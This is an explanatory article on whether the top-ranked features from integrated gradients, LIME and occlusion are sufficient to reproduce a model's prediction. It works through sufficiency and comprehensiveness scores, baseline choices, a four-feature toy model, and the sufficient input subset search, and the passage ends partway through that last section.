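# Do the top features of integrated gradients, LIME and perturbation methods suffice to reproduce a model's prediction?

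## What it means for highlighted inputs to be sufficient

Feature attribution methods explain individual predictions of machine-learning models. Given a model and one input, a method assigns each part of the input a score that estimates how much it contributed to the output. The scores are usually shown as highlighting, with the words of a text or the regions of a photograph shaded by score. One test of the highlighting keeps only the highest-scoring parts, hides the rest, and runs the model again. If the prediction stays the same, the highlighted parts were in some sense sufficient for it, but the main difficulty is defining that sense precisely.

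Consider a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, which labels film reviews positive or negative. For the review "Slow start, but superb and moving" it returns "positive" with a confidence of 0.90. (All figures for this review are fictitious.) The features are whatever parts of the input one can score and hide separately, here the six words; in other settings they are pixels, image regions or the bases of a DNA sequence. An attribution is then a list of six numbers:

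| slow | start | but | superb | and | moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.12 | −0.03 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

Sorting the words by score, from high to low, gives "superb", "moving", "but", "and", "start", "slow". The top-k features are the first k in that order. A negative score marks a word that pulled the confidence down, but *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that some methods give only non-negative scores. If the words were ranked by the size of their scores, ignoring the signs, "slow" would move from last place to third, and a test that keeps three words would keep it.

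Attribution methods compute their scores in different ways. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes as the features change) along a path from an uninformative input to the real one. LIME runs the model on many copies of the input with random parts hidden and fits a weighted linear model to the outputs. Perturbation methods alter or hide parts of the input and measure how much the output changes. The resulting rankings often differ. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical order. It is therefore important to test the highlighted features rather than only inspect them.

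### Masking and the baseline

A text classifier has no setting for "this word is unknown". To mask a feature, the tester has to delete it or replace it, usually with a value from a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of information. Common baselines are a vector of zeros, the average over the data, or a blurred copy of an image. *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (Bassan, Eliav and Gur, 2025) notes that the mask token is a natural choice for language models trained to guess hidden words. None of these replacements is neutral, and masked inputs may also be unlike anything in the training data, which complicates every version of the test.

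A toy model from Sarpong and Commey shows how much IG's attributions can depend on the baseline. The model multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and the input is (1, 1), so the output is 1. With the baseline (0, 0), IG assigns one half to each feature. With the baseline (1, 0), it assigns everything to the second feature. Both attributions are correct, since each divides up the change in output from a different baseline.

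Sufficiency also depends on the values used to fill in the removed features. If we keep only the second feature, the output falls to 0 when we fill the first from (0, 0) but stays at 1 when we fill it from (1, 0). The claim that the second feature is sufficient is therefore incomplete without the value used for the first.

### The sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores

Let $f(x)$ be the model's confidence, on the full input, in the class it predicted. Let $S$ be the set of top features, $x_S$ the input with only those features kept, and $x_{\setminus S}$ the input with those features removed. Then

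$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_S), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}).$$

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for explanations of text classifiers, define both scores this way, building on earlier work. A low sufficiency score is good, because little confidence disappears along with the other words. A high comprehensiveness score is good, because taking the top words away does damage. For the film review, the scores might come out as follows:

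| k | Top words | Confidence, top words only | Sufficiency | Confidence, top words removed | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | superb | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 2 | superb, moving | 0.93 | −0.03 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| 3 | superb, moving, but | 0.94 | −0.04 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

With two words, the sufficiency score is negative because the classifier is more confident than it was on the whole review, where "slow" lowered its confidence. Under the signed formula, this counts as better than a perfect match. Subhash and colleagues define both scores as absolute differences, so −0.03 becomes a small error of 0.03. If the aim is to reproduce the model's output, the absolute version fits better, because the signed version gives a ranking a better score for leaving out contrary evidence.

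Both scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Suppose the classifier returned 0.88 for a review with every word masked. Any six words in any order would then score close to 0.02 on sufficiency at k = 0, and a good ranking could hardly do better. DeYoung and colleagues therefore report results for randomly assigned importance scores on the same model.

### Fixing the size or fixing the threshold

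The table shows the model's confidence for a fixed number of kept words. One can also set a confidence threshold, add words in ranked order until the model reaches it, and count them. For the film review, the model needs two words to reach a threshold of 0.85 and one to reach 0.80.

The count is easy to interpret and adapts to inputs that need more evidence than others. But it depends on a sharp threshold, so a ranking that reaches 0.849 with its first word and crosses the threshold only with its fifth looks far worse than it is. Using a fixed number of features, k, avoids this problem, but the choice of k is arbitrary. DeYoung and colleagues base k on the average length of human rationales in each dataset, where a rationale is the subset of features that someone offers as the explanation.

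They also average over several sizes, keeping or removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens (words or pieces of words). Using percentages makes texts of different lengths comparable, and averaging means the result doesn't depend on a single k. But averaging signed scores can hide changes in the prediction. Over the three rows above, the mean absolute difference is 0.05, while the mean signed sufficiency is about 0.003, which looks nearly perfect because a loss of 0.08 and two small gains almost cancel out.

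Both forms of the test check only the sets that a ranking produces, and these may not be the best ones available. A ranking of six words produces seven of the 64 possible subsets, counting the empty one. Searching the rest quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. Bassan and colleagues prove that finding a smallest sufficient set against a fixed baseline is NP-complete for a standard type of neural network, which puts it among problems with no known efficient general solution. The problem is easier for some linear models. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (Subercaseaux, Arenas and Meel, 2025) shows that if the features are binary and each hidden one is present or absent with equal probability, adding features in order of their signed weights yields a smallest set for any required probability. Neural networks have no such guarantee, so the film review result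 shows only that the classifier needs at most two words, and "moving" alone might have reached 0.85.

### Enough for which fillings?

So far, one baseline has replaced all the hidden values. Bassan and colleagues distinguish this case from two others, and all three definitions require the predicted class, but not the exact confidence, to stay the same. The baseline definition requires this only when the hidden values are set to one particular baseline. The probabilistic definition draws the hidden values at random from some distribution and requires the class to stay the same with at least a chosen probability, such as 95 percent. The robust definition requires the class to stay the same for all hidden values within a stated domain, which suits safety-critical systems, where a single bad case may matter.

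"Superb" and "moving" passed the fixed-baseline test. But with those words fixed in fourth and sixth position, the four gaps can also be filled to give "This was neither superb nor moving". The pair is therefore not sufficient for every way of filling the gaps, and few sets of words would be. Filling the gaps with random words would almost never produce that sentence.

An example from Subercaseaux and colleagues shows how large the difference can be. A linear model has 1,000 yes/no features. The first has weight 1,000, the other 999 have weight 1 each, and the model returns "yes" when the weights of the features present add up to at least 1,250. The input has all 1,000 features. To guarantee a "yes" whatever values the hidden features take, one must keep the first feature and any 250 others, 251 in total. If each hidden feature is instead present with probability one half, the first feature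 is enough by itself with probability at least 0.999999, since about 500 of the others will be present and only 250 are needed. If the hidden features are set to a fixed baseline, the number that must be kept depends on the baseline. It is 251 again for a baseline of zeros, but zero for a baseline of ones, which is identical to the input.

*Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* (2024) averages the model's output over random fillings and requires the average to lie within a tolerance of $f(x)$. This doesn't guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. If $f(x)$ is 0.70 and the model outputs 1.00 for 70 percent of the fillings and 0.00 for the other 30 percent, the average matches $f(x)$ exactly, even though the predicted class changes for that 30 percent.

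Sufficiency also depends on the distribution from which the replacement words are drawn. Drawing words independently produces gibberish, so *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (2021) uses a model of how features occur together to keep the replacements realistic. But realistic text after "superb and" is mostly more praise, so "superb" may be judged sufficient partly because of the words that tend to accompany it. The result then reflects how reviews are written as much as how the classifier behaves. A fixed baseline at least avoids this problem, and it needs only one run of the model per kept set.

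### Sufficient features need not be necessary

Suppose a model outputs 1 when at least one of two features is present, a logical OR, and the input contains both. Keep either feature alone and the output is still 1. Remove either one and the output is still 1 as well, so each is sufficient and neither is necessary. Under a logical AND, where the output is 1 only when both are present, removing either feature brings the output down to 0, yet neither can restore it alone. With a zero baseline and one top feature, the scores are exact opposites:

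| Model | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1 |

In a review, "superb and moving" behaves roughly like the OR, since either word alone indicates a positive review, while "not bad" behaves like the AND, since it takes both words.

Integrated gradients can give two models the same scores even when a single feature is sufficient for only one of them. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), it splits the credit evenly for both $x_1 x_2$, which is an AND, and $x_1 + x_2 - x_1 x_2$, a smooth version of OR. Keeping either feature alone reproduces the prediction for OR but not for AND. A ranking that fails at k = 1 may therefore have failed because no single feature is sufficient.

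In either model, the two features together are both sufficient and necessary. *Sufficient and Necessary Explanations (and What Lies in Between)* generalises this by searching for small sets that do well on a weighted mix of sufficiency and necessity. A set that is sufficient but not necessary can miss important features, because the features left out may contain a second, independent basis for the prediction.

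Definitions of necessity vary about as much as those of sufficiency. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) changes a single feature and measures necessity as the share of those changes that flip the prediction. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) calls a set of features necessary if varying their values changes the class with more than a chosen probability. Comprehensiveness instead measures the drop in the model's confidence. A fall from 0.90 to 0.55 gives a comprehensiveness of 0.35, even though the predicted class stays the same in a two-class problem.

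The definitions of necessity and sufficiency also can't be derived from each other by swapping terms. In logic, if x is necessary for y, then y is sufficient for x, but x may not be sufficient for y. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (2021) notes that with causes, x can be necessary for y without y being sufficient for x.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

Whether the highlighted words are sufficient is a separate question from whether they strike a reader as good reasons. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. If positive reviews in the training data often contained "but", a classifier might rely mainly on that word. Readers would then find an attribution that ranked "superb" first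 more convincing than one that ranked "but" first, even though only the second would be faithful.

Asking people to rate explanations therefore measures plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that anyone able to judge faithfulness by eye would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also improve people's decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights and perform better, although the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

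Masking tests don't require people to judge which words matter, and they apply to wrong predictions as well as correct ones. But they give only indirect evidence of faithfulness. In the OR model, a ranking that puts the first feature on top gets a perfect sufficiency score even if the model used only the second feature when it processed the full input. Highlighting also relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that the parts of an input contribute independently of one another, and both the OR and AND models violate it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some inputs for reasons like these, so they want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models, tasks and kinds of input, instead of classifying it as faithful or unfaithful.

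## Three methods worked out on one small model

Integrated gradients, LIME and occlusion can put the same features in opposite orders even when nothing goes wrong in computing them. A model with four features is enough to show why:

$$f(x_1,x_2,x_3,x_4) = 0.6\,(x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2) + 0.4\,x_3x_4.$$

The model is invented, and the scores below come from applying each method's formula to it by hand. A feature equals 1 when present and 0 when masked. The model outputs 1 for the input, which has all four features, and 0 for the baseline, which has none. The first term is the smooth OR from the previous section, scaled to 0.6, and the second is the AND, scaled to 0.4. Features 1 and 2 are therefore redundant, like "superb" and "moving", while features 3 and 4 affect the output only together, like "not" and "bad".

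### Occlusion

Occlusion is the simplest of the three. Run the model on the full input, mask one feature, run the model again and record the drop. Then restore that feature and move on to the next. The score of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input with only feature $i$ masked.

Masking feature 1 leaves feature 2 in place, so the output stays at 1 and feature 1 scores 0. Feature 2 scores 0 for the same reason. Masking feature 3 breaks the AND and lowers the output to 0.6, so feature 3 scores 0.4, as does feature 4. The attribution is (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4), which adds up to 0.8. The output rose by 1 between the baseline and the input, so these scores are not shares of the prediction. The scores would add up to twice the output for a pure AND of two features, and to zero for a pure OR.

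Occlusion takes $d + 1$ runs of the model for $d$ features, which is five runs here and 201 for a text of 200 words. Masking a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels one pixel at a time would take 50,177 runs, so image researchers mask larger areas. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes sliding a grey square over the image and monitoring the classifier's output to test whether the model had located the object or was relying on the surroundings.

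Someone also has to choose the size of the square. The appendix of *Grad-CAM* (2016) compares squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and chooses 35 as a good compromise between sharp and smooth maps. Overlapping squares require a rule for combining the runs. *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) divides each run's drop by the original output and adds the result to the score of every pixel that the mask covered. After all the runs, it divides the scores by their total, which is the only reason they always sum to 1.

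Other perturbation methods mask many regions at once, choosing them at random or by optimisation.

### Integrated gradients

One forward and one backward pass through a network yield the gradients for all features together. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value gives an attribution that takes little compute, usually called gradient × input. This method can fail when the output saturates, meaning that it stops changing as the input grows. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a single-input network, $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays there as $x$ increases. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so the only feature gets a score of zero even though it produced the whole output.

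Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients partly to rule this out. They require that if an input and a baseline differ in one feature and the model gives them different outputs, that feature gets a non-zero score. They call this requirement sensitivity.

The four-feature model saturates too. Its gradient for feature 1 is $0.6(1 - x_2)$, which is zero at the full input because feature 2 already makes the OR true. Gradient × input therefore gives (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4), the same as occlusion. With a zero baseline, the two methods agree for any model that is linear in each feature separately. They differ on the one-input network, where occlusion moves $x$ from 2 to 0 and correctly measures a drop of 1. Occlusion thus avoids the saturation that a feature causes by itself, but not the saturation caused by another feature.

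Integrated gradients avoids both by collecting gradients along the whole way from the baseline to the input. Let $x'$ be the baseline. The straight line between the two consists of the points $x' + \alpha(x - x')$, with $\alpha$ going from 0 to 1, and the score of feature $i$ is

$$a_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

A feature's integrated gradients score is its change from the baseline to the input, multiplied by the average gradient along that line. For the one-input network, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so the average is one half. The feature changes by 2, so its score is 1.

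On the four-feature model, all features equal $\alpha$ at point $\alpha$ along the path. The gradient for feature 1 is $0.6(1 - \alpha)$, which falls from 0.6 to 0 and averages 0.3. The gradient for feature 3 is $0.4\alpha$, which rises from 0 to 0.4 and averages 0.2. The attributions are (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), so features 1 and 2 rank above 3 and 4, the reverse of the ranking from occlusion.

These scores sum to 1, which is the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline. This property, completeness, holds for integrated gradients in general:

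$$\sum_i a_i = f(x) - f(x').$$

As $\alpha$ increases, the output changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the distance $x_i - x'_i$. Integrating each feature's term from 0 to 1 gives that feature's score, so the scores add up to the total change in output, which proves completeness. Completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, the whole change goes to that feature.

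But completeness does not determine how to divide the total when several features differ. Four scores of 0.25 would also be complete. Any other path from baseline to input also gives complete scores, usually different ones. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to interchangeable features that have equal input values and equal baseline values. They also require implementation invariance, meaning that two networks that compute the same function must get the same attributions. Path methods meet this condition, but according to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the backpropagation methods DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation do not.

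Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, argue that these axioms are too restrictive to serve as a foundation. They start from three conditions: completeness, linearity (the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of the attributions) and a zero score for any feature that never affects the output. They prove that, on smooth models, every method that meets all three gives the gradient at some reference point multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If the method also meets a continuity condition, the model's curvature limits the size of the remainder, so on nearly linear models all such methods behave much like gradient × input.

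The four-feature model is far from linear. If the reference point is halfway between baseline and input, the gradient term equals the integrated gradients exactly. If the reference point is the input, the gradient term is (0, 0, 0.4, 0.4) and the remainder is (0.3, 0.3, −0.2, −0.2), which is large enough to reverse the features' ranking.

**Steps and cost.** In practice a program replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ equally spaced points:

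$$a_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This takes $m$ gradient evaluations regardless of the number of features, and each evaluation requires a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 percent of the integral, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation system. They advise comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(x')$ and adding steps if the two don't match.

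That check is sensible but it can miss errors in the ranking. On the four-feature model, the sum gives $0.3(1 - 1/m)$ for features 1 and 2 and $0.2(1 + 1/m)$ for features 3 and 4:

| Steps | Features 1 and 2 | Features 3 and 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.285 | 0.21 | 0.99 |

With four steps the total is only 5 percent off, but the order is still reversed. Two scores are too low and two are too high, so most of the error cancels in the total. Taking the gradient at the middle of each interval instead of its end would remove the error on this model.

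### LIME

LIME needs only the model's outputs, so it works for models without a usable gradient. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) first describes the input as a list of yes/no features. For a text, each feature records whether a word is present. For an image, each feature records whether a patch of similar neighbouring pixels (a superpixel) has its original colours or is plain grey.

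The algorithm then draws $N$ random masks. For each one it picks at random how many features to keep, picks which ones, and runs the model on the result. It weights each masked copy $z$ by its closeness to the original input $x$, using the proximity kernel

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $D$ is a distance and $\sigma$ is the kernel's width. A small width makes heavily masked copies count for almost nothing, and a very large one makes all copies count about equally. Next, LIME fits a linear model $g$, the surrogate, by choosing the weights that minimise

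$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - g(z')\big)^2,$$

where $z'$ is the yes/no list for the copy $z$. The weights of the surrogate are the attribution.

Ribeiro and colleagues limit the surrogate to $K$ features because one with hundreds of weights would be hard to read. They first choose the features with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then refit the surrogate by least squares on those features alone. The limit matters for a sufficiency test because an explanation with $K = 2$ doesn't rank the other features, so it can't supply a top three.

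LIME requires $N$ runs of the model plus a regression, which usually takes little computation by comparison. With $N = 5{,}000$, Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction of a random forest with 1,000 trees, but around ten minutes for an image classifier. For the 200-word text, 5,000 runs is about 25 times as many as occlusion needs. In principle $N$ doesn't depend on the number of features, but a longer input means more weights to estimate from the same sample. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) reports unstable explanations below about 4,000 samples on one dataset of film reviews.

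A simplified version of LIME shows what the surrogate's weights measure. It keeps each feature independently with probability $p$, weights all copies equally, draws unlimited samples and skips the sparsity step. A feature's weight is then the average output when the feature is present minus the average output when it is absent.

Feature 1 changes the prediction only when feature 2 is absent, which has probability $1 - p$, and it then changes it by 0.6. Features 1 and 2 therefore each have weight $0.6(1 - p)$. Feature 3 changes the prediction only when feature 4 is present, so features 3 and 4 each have weight $0.4p$. All four weights are equal at $p = 0.6$. Features 1 and 2 rank first below that value, and features 3 and 4 rank first above it. At $p = 0.5$ the attribution is (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2), the same as for integrated gradients, and at $p = 0.8$ it is (0.12, 0.12, 0.32, 0.32).

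The kernel has much the same effect as $p$. Suppose all masks are equally likely and the kernel multiplies a copy's weight by a constant $w$ below 1 for every masked feature. The fit is then the same as with $p = 1/(1 + w)$ and no kernel. Without the kernel, $w = 1$ and $p$ is one half; the ranking flips at $w = 2/3$. A narrower neighbourhood means a lower $w$ and so a higher $p$, which makes the explanation more like occlusion.

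A linear surrogate cannot represent the OR or the AND. At $p = 0.5$, the best linear fit accounts for two thirds of the variance in the four-feature model's outputs, and the interactions within the two pairs account for the rest. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a sparse linear surrogate may not be faithful if the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, and they suggest measuring the fit on the sampled copies and reporting it to the user. Sundararajan and colleagues also object that the sampled neighbourhood may lie entirely within a flat part of the function. This problem appears in the simplified version as $p$ approaches 1 and the scores of features 1 and 2 shrink to zero.

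**The real sampler and kernel.** LIME's standard software for text works differently from the simplified version. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out its procedure. For a text with $d$ distinct words, it picks a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, each equally likely, and deletes $s$ words chosen at random, along with all their repetitions. Words therefore don't disappear independently of each other. The weight of a copy depends only on how many words are missing:

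$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}\big)^2}{2\nu^2}\right),$$

with a default width $\nu$ of 0.25. With four words, a copy with one deletion has weight 0.87, and copies with two, three and four deletions have weights of 0.50, 0.14 and 0.0003. The software fits the surrogate by ridge regression, which adds a penalty on large weights, but with the default 5,000 samples and a few dozen distinct words the penalty is negligible.

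Mardaoui and Garreau also derive an exact formula for the limit of LIME's weights as the number of samples grows, omitting the sparsity step. For the four-feature model, the formula gives about (0.18, 0.18, 0.30, 0.30) at the default kernel width and about (0.32, 0.32, 0.22, 0.22) for a very wide kernel. The order flips at a width of about 0.40. So the simplification doesn't cause the reversal, and LIME with default settings agrees with occlusion on this model.

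Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose the width and consider the default unsatisfactory in many respects. In one of their examples, the weight of the word "came" is negative at a width of about 0.1 and positive above 0.2. But they find that LIME behaves well on simple models. For instance, if a model only checks whether one word is present, LIME gives that word a weight of 1 and all others 0.

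### One quantity behind all three rankings

The three methods differ mainly in how many other features are present when they measure a feature's effect. Let $e_i(p)$ be the average change in output from adding feature $i$ when each other feature is present with probability $p$. On the four-feature model, $e_i(p)$ is $0.6(1 - p)$ for features 1 and 2 and $0.4p$ for features 3 and 4. These values equal the weights in simplified LIME.

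| Method | Other features present | Features 1 and 2 | Features 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping one feature alone | none ($p = 0$) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Simplified LIME | a share $p$, here 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| Occlusion | all ($p = 1$) | 0 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | average over $p$ from 0 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

The ranking of the two pairs depends on $p$, because redundant features have their largest effect when few other features are present, while complementary features have their largest effect when all the others are present.

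This description is correct for occlusion and simplified LIME on any model, since both methods run the model only on inputs in which each feature is either fully present or fully masked. For integrated gradients, whether it is correct depends on the function. It is correct for multilinear functions, including the four-feature model. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) defines these as sums of products in which no variable appears more than once in the same product.

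The reason is that setting every variable to $\alpha$ has the same effect as making each feature present with probability $\alpha$. The gradient for feature 3 is $0.4x_4$, for example. On the straight line this equals $0.4\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is also the probability that feature 4 is present. The gradient at each point of the line is therefore $e_i(\alpha)$, and

$$a_i = \int_0^1 e_i(p)\,dp.$$

The same integral gives the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. A feature's Shapley value is usually defined as the average change it makes when the features are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. Feature 1 comes before feature 2 in half of the orders and adds 0.6 in those, so its value is 0.3. Feature 3 comes after feature 4 in half of the orders and adds 0.4 in those, so its value is 0.2. In *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate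 Shapley Values*, Okhrati and Lipani (2020) estimate the integral by stepping through values of $p$, drawing random sets of features at each value and averaging the effects. This avoids listing all the orders, which already number more than 3.6 million for ten features.

Sun and Sundararajan compare two rules for dividing costs in economics, one that follows the straight line, as integrated gradients does, and one that averages over orders, as the Shapley value does. They show that the two rules agree exactly when the function is the sum of a multilinear function and separate functions of single variables. Sundararajan and colleagues give an example where they differ, $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is always the smaller of the two on the straight line. The Shapley value assigns one half to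 each feature, because the output rises only when the second of the two changes from its baseline value to its input value, and each feature is second in half of the orders.

Neural networks are rarely multilinear in their inputs. Their integrated gradients depend on how they respond to half-darkened photographs or half-shrunk word vectors, inputs that occlusion and LIME never use. Averaging over orders has a similar problem because it relies on mixtures of input and baseline that may be unlike anything in the training data.

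The link to $p$ explains why no list of four scores can show which features are redundant and which are complementary. An attribution of (0.3, 0.3, 0.2, 0.2) would fit a weighted sum of four independent features just as well. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (Butler, Feng and Djurić, 2025) recovers the missing information by applying integrated gradients a second time, to each feature's score as a function of the input. On the four-feature model, this splits feature 1's score of 0.3 into 0.45 for the feature itself and −0.15 for its interaction with feature 2, which is negative because the two are redundant. Feature 3's score of 0.2 splits into 0.10 for itself and 0.10 for its interaction with feature 4, which is positive because the two are complementary.

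### The sufficiency test on the three rankings

We keep the top features of each ranking, set the rest to zero and run the model. Ties within a pair don't matter, because its members are interchangeable. The table gives the output for each number of features kept, with the sufficiency score in brackets.

| Features kept | IG's order (1, 2, 3, 4) | Occlusion's order (3, 4, 1, 2) | Best possible set |
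|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.0) | 0.6 (0.4) |
| 2 | 0.6 (0.4) | 0.4 (0.6) | 0.6 (0.4) |
| 3 | 0.6 (0.4) | 1.0 (0.0) | 1.0 (0.0) |
| Mean sufficiency | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.27 |

Integrated gradients (IG) has the better average, but occlusion does better at three features. If the output is a probability and the model answers "yes" above 0.5, the first feature in IG's order is enough to reproduce the answer, while occlusion's order needs three. If the output must be at least 0.9, occlusion's order still needs three features, but IG's needs all four. LIME matches either IG or occlusion depending on its settings, and at the default width it scores 0.53.

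Occlusion does badly when only one feature is kept because it ranks features by how much the output drops when each is removed. Removing its top feature therefore causes the largest drop, so no ranking can beat it on comprehensiveness when the test removes a single feature. Here that score is 0.4 for occlusion's order and 0 for IG's. Similarly, ranking features by the output each produces alone would guarantee the best result when a single feature is kept. Neither guarantee extends to larger sets. Averaged over one, two and three removed features, comprehensiveness is 0.53 for IG's order and 0.40 for occlusion's.

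IG's order fails at three features because of the redundant pair. Once feature 1 is in the set, feature 2 adds nothing, but the two have equal scores, so they are adjacent in the ranking. As a result, the top three include feature 2 instead of feature 4. The order 1, 3, 4, 2 would match the best possible set at every size. A method that gives equal scores to features 1 and 2, and equal scores to features 3 and 4, can't produce this order unless all four scores are tied and the tie happens to be broken that way.

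Equal scores are still reasonable for describing how much each feature contributed, since features 1 and 2 are interchangeable in the model. They are a poor guide to choosing a small set, because the value of a second feature depends on which one is already in the set. A high sufficiency score can therefore result from choosing the set by ranking individual scores, even if each score is correct by the method's own definition. Backward selection, which repeats occlusion after each removal, accounts for the features that remain and finds a best order on this model.

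The comparison also depends on the test's baseline. So far, all three methods and the test have masked features with zeros. In *Evaluating XAI*, a university lecture, Covert and Lee (2022) warn that a test favours explanations that remove features the same way it does. Their example is SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values, which does better on tests that mask with zeros if it also masks with zeros than if it fills the gaps with values from the data.

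On the four-feature model, the result reverses if the test sets missing features to 0.5 instead of 0 and both rankings stay the same. Because the model is multilinear, this gives its average output when each missing feature is present with probability one half. The outputs are now 0.70, 0.70 and 0.80 for the integrated gradients ranking, and 0.65, 0.85 and 1.00 for the occlusion ranking. The mean sufficiency score is 0.27 for integrated gradients and 0.17 for occlusion, so occlusion now has the better ranking.

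## Beer reviews and DNA sequences: how many features each ranking needs

Backward selection found a best order on the four-feature model by repeating occlusion after each removal. Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019) built a method on this idea in *What made you do this?* and compared it with integrated gradients (IG), LIME and single-feature perturbation on neural networks for text and DNA. They set a threshold for the model's output and counted how many features each ranking needed to reach it. In beer reviews, all four methods typically needed less than a tenth of the words. Their method needed the fewest, but part of its lead over IG and LIME probably comes from how they set up the comparison.

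### Sufficient input subsets

A sufficient input subset (SIS) is a small set of features that keeps the model's output at or above a threshold $\tau$ when a mask replaces all other features. One input can contain several. Carter and colleagues look for non-overlapping sets such that each reaches the threshold by itself, no smaller subset of it does, and the output falls below the threshold once all the sets are masked together.

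Checking every subset would take far too long, so they approximate these conditions with a three-step procedure:

1. **Backward selection.** Start from the full input. Try masking each remaining feature, and permanently mask the one whose removal leaves the output highest. Continue until every feature is masked, and record the order.
2. **Rebuilding.** Start from the fully masked input and restore features in reverse order, beginning with the last one removed. Stop when the output reaches $\tau$. The restored features are the first SIS.
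3. **Repeating.** Mask that set for good and run the first two steps on the remaining features. Stop when those features together no longer reach $\tau$.

The table follows backward selection on the four-feature model, with ties broken by masking the higher-numbered feature.

| Features left | Output if 1 goes | if 2 goes | if 3 goes | if 4 goes | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2 |
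| 1, 3, 4 | 0.4 | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 4 |
| 1, 3 | 0.0 | – | 0.6 | – | 3 |
| 1 | 0.0 | – | – | – | 1 |

The threshold is 0.5. Feature 1 was removed last, so rebuilding starts with it, and it alone gives an output of 0.6, which is high enough. The first SIS is therefore {1}. Running the procedure again on features 2, 3 and 4 gives {2}. Features 3 and 4 together produce only 0.4, which is below the threshold, so the search ends.

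The result shows that features 1 and 2 are alternatives, which no list of four scores could do. With a threshold of 0.3, the search would also return the complementary pair {3, 4} as one set. With a threshold of 0.9, it would return {1, 3, 4}, whereas adding features in IG's order reaches that threshold only with all four.

Removing any single feature from an SIS drops the model's output below the threshold. Suppose rebuilding stops at five features. When backward selection reached those five, it removed the feature whose loss left the output highest. The remaining four fell short of the threshold, or rebuilding would have stopped there, so removing any other feature would have fallen short too. But a set with two fewer features might still reach the threshold, and so might a smaller set that the search never tested.

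This can happen in a model with three features whose output is the larger of $0.6x_1$ and $x_2x_3$, with a threshold of 0.5. Backward selection masks feature 1 first, because features 2 and 3 keep the output at 1 without it. The first SIS is therefore {2, 3}, and the search finds {1} only on its second pass, although {1} is half the size. In models like this one, which take the maximum over separate groups of features, the procedure returns the groups in order of strength rather than size.

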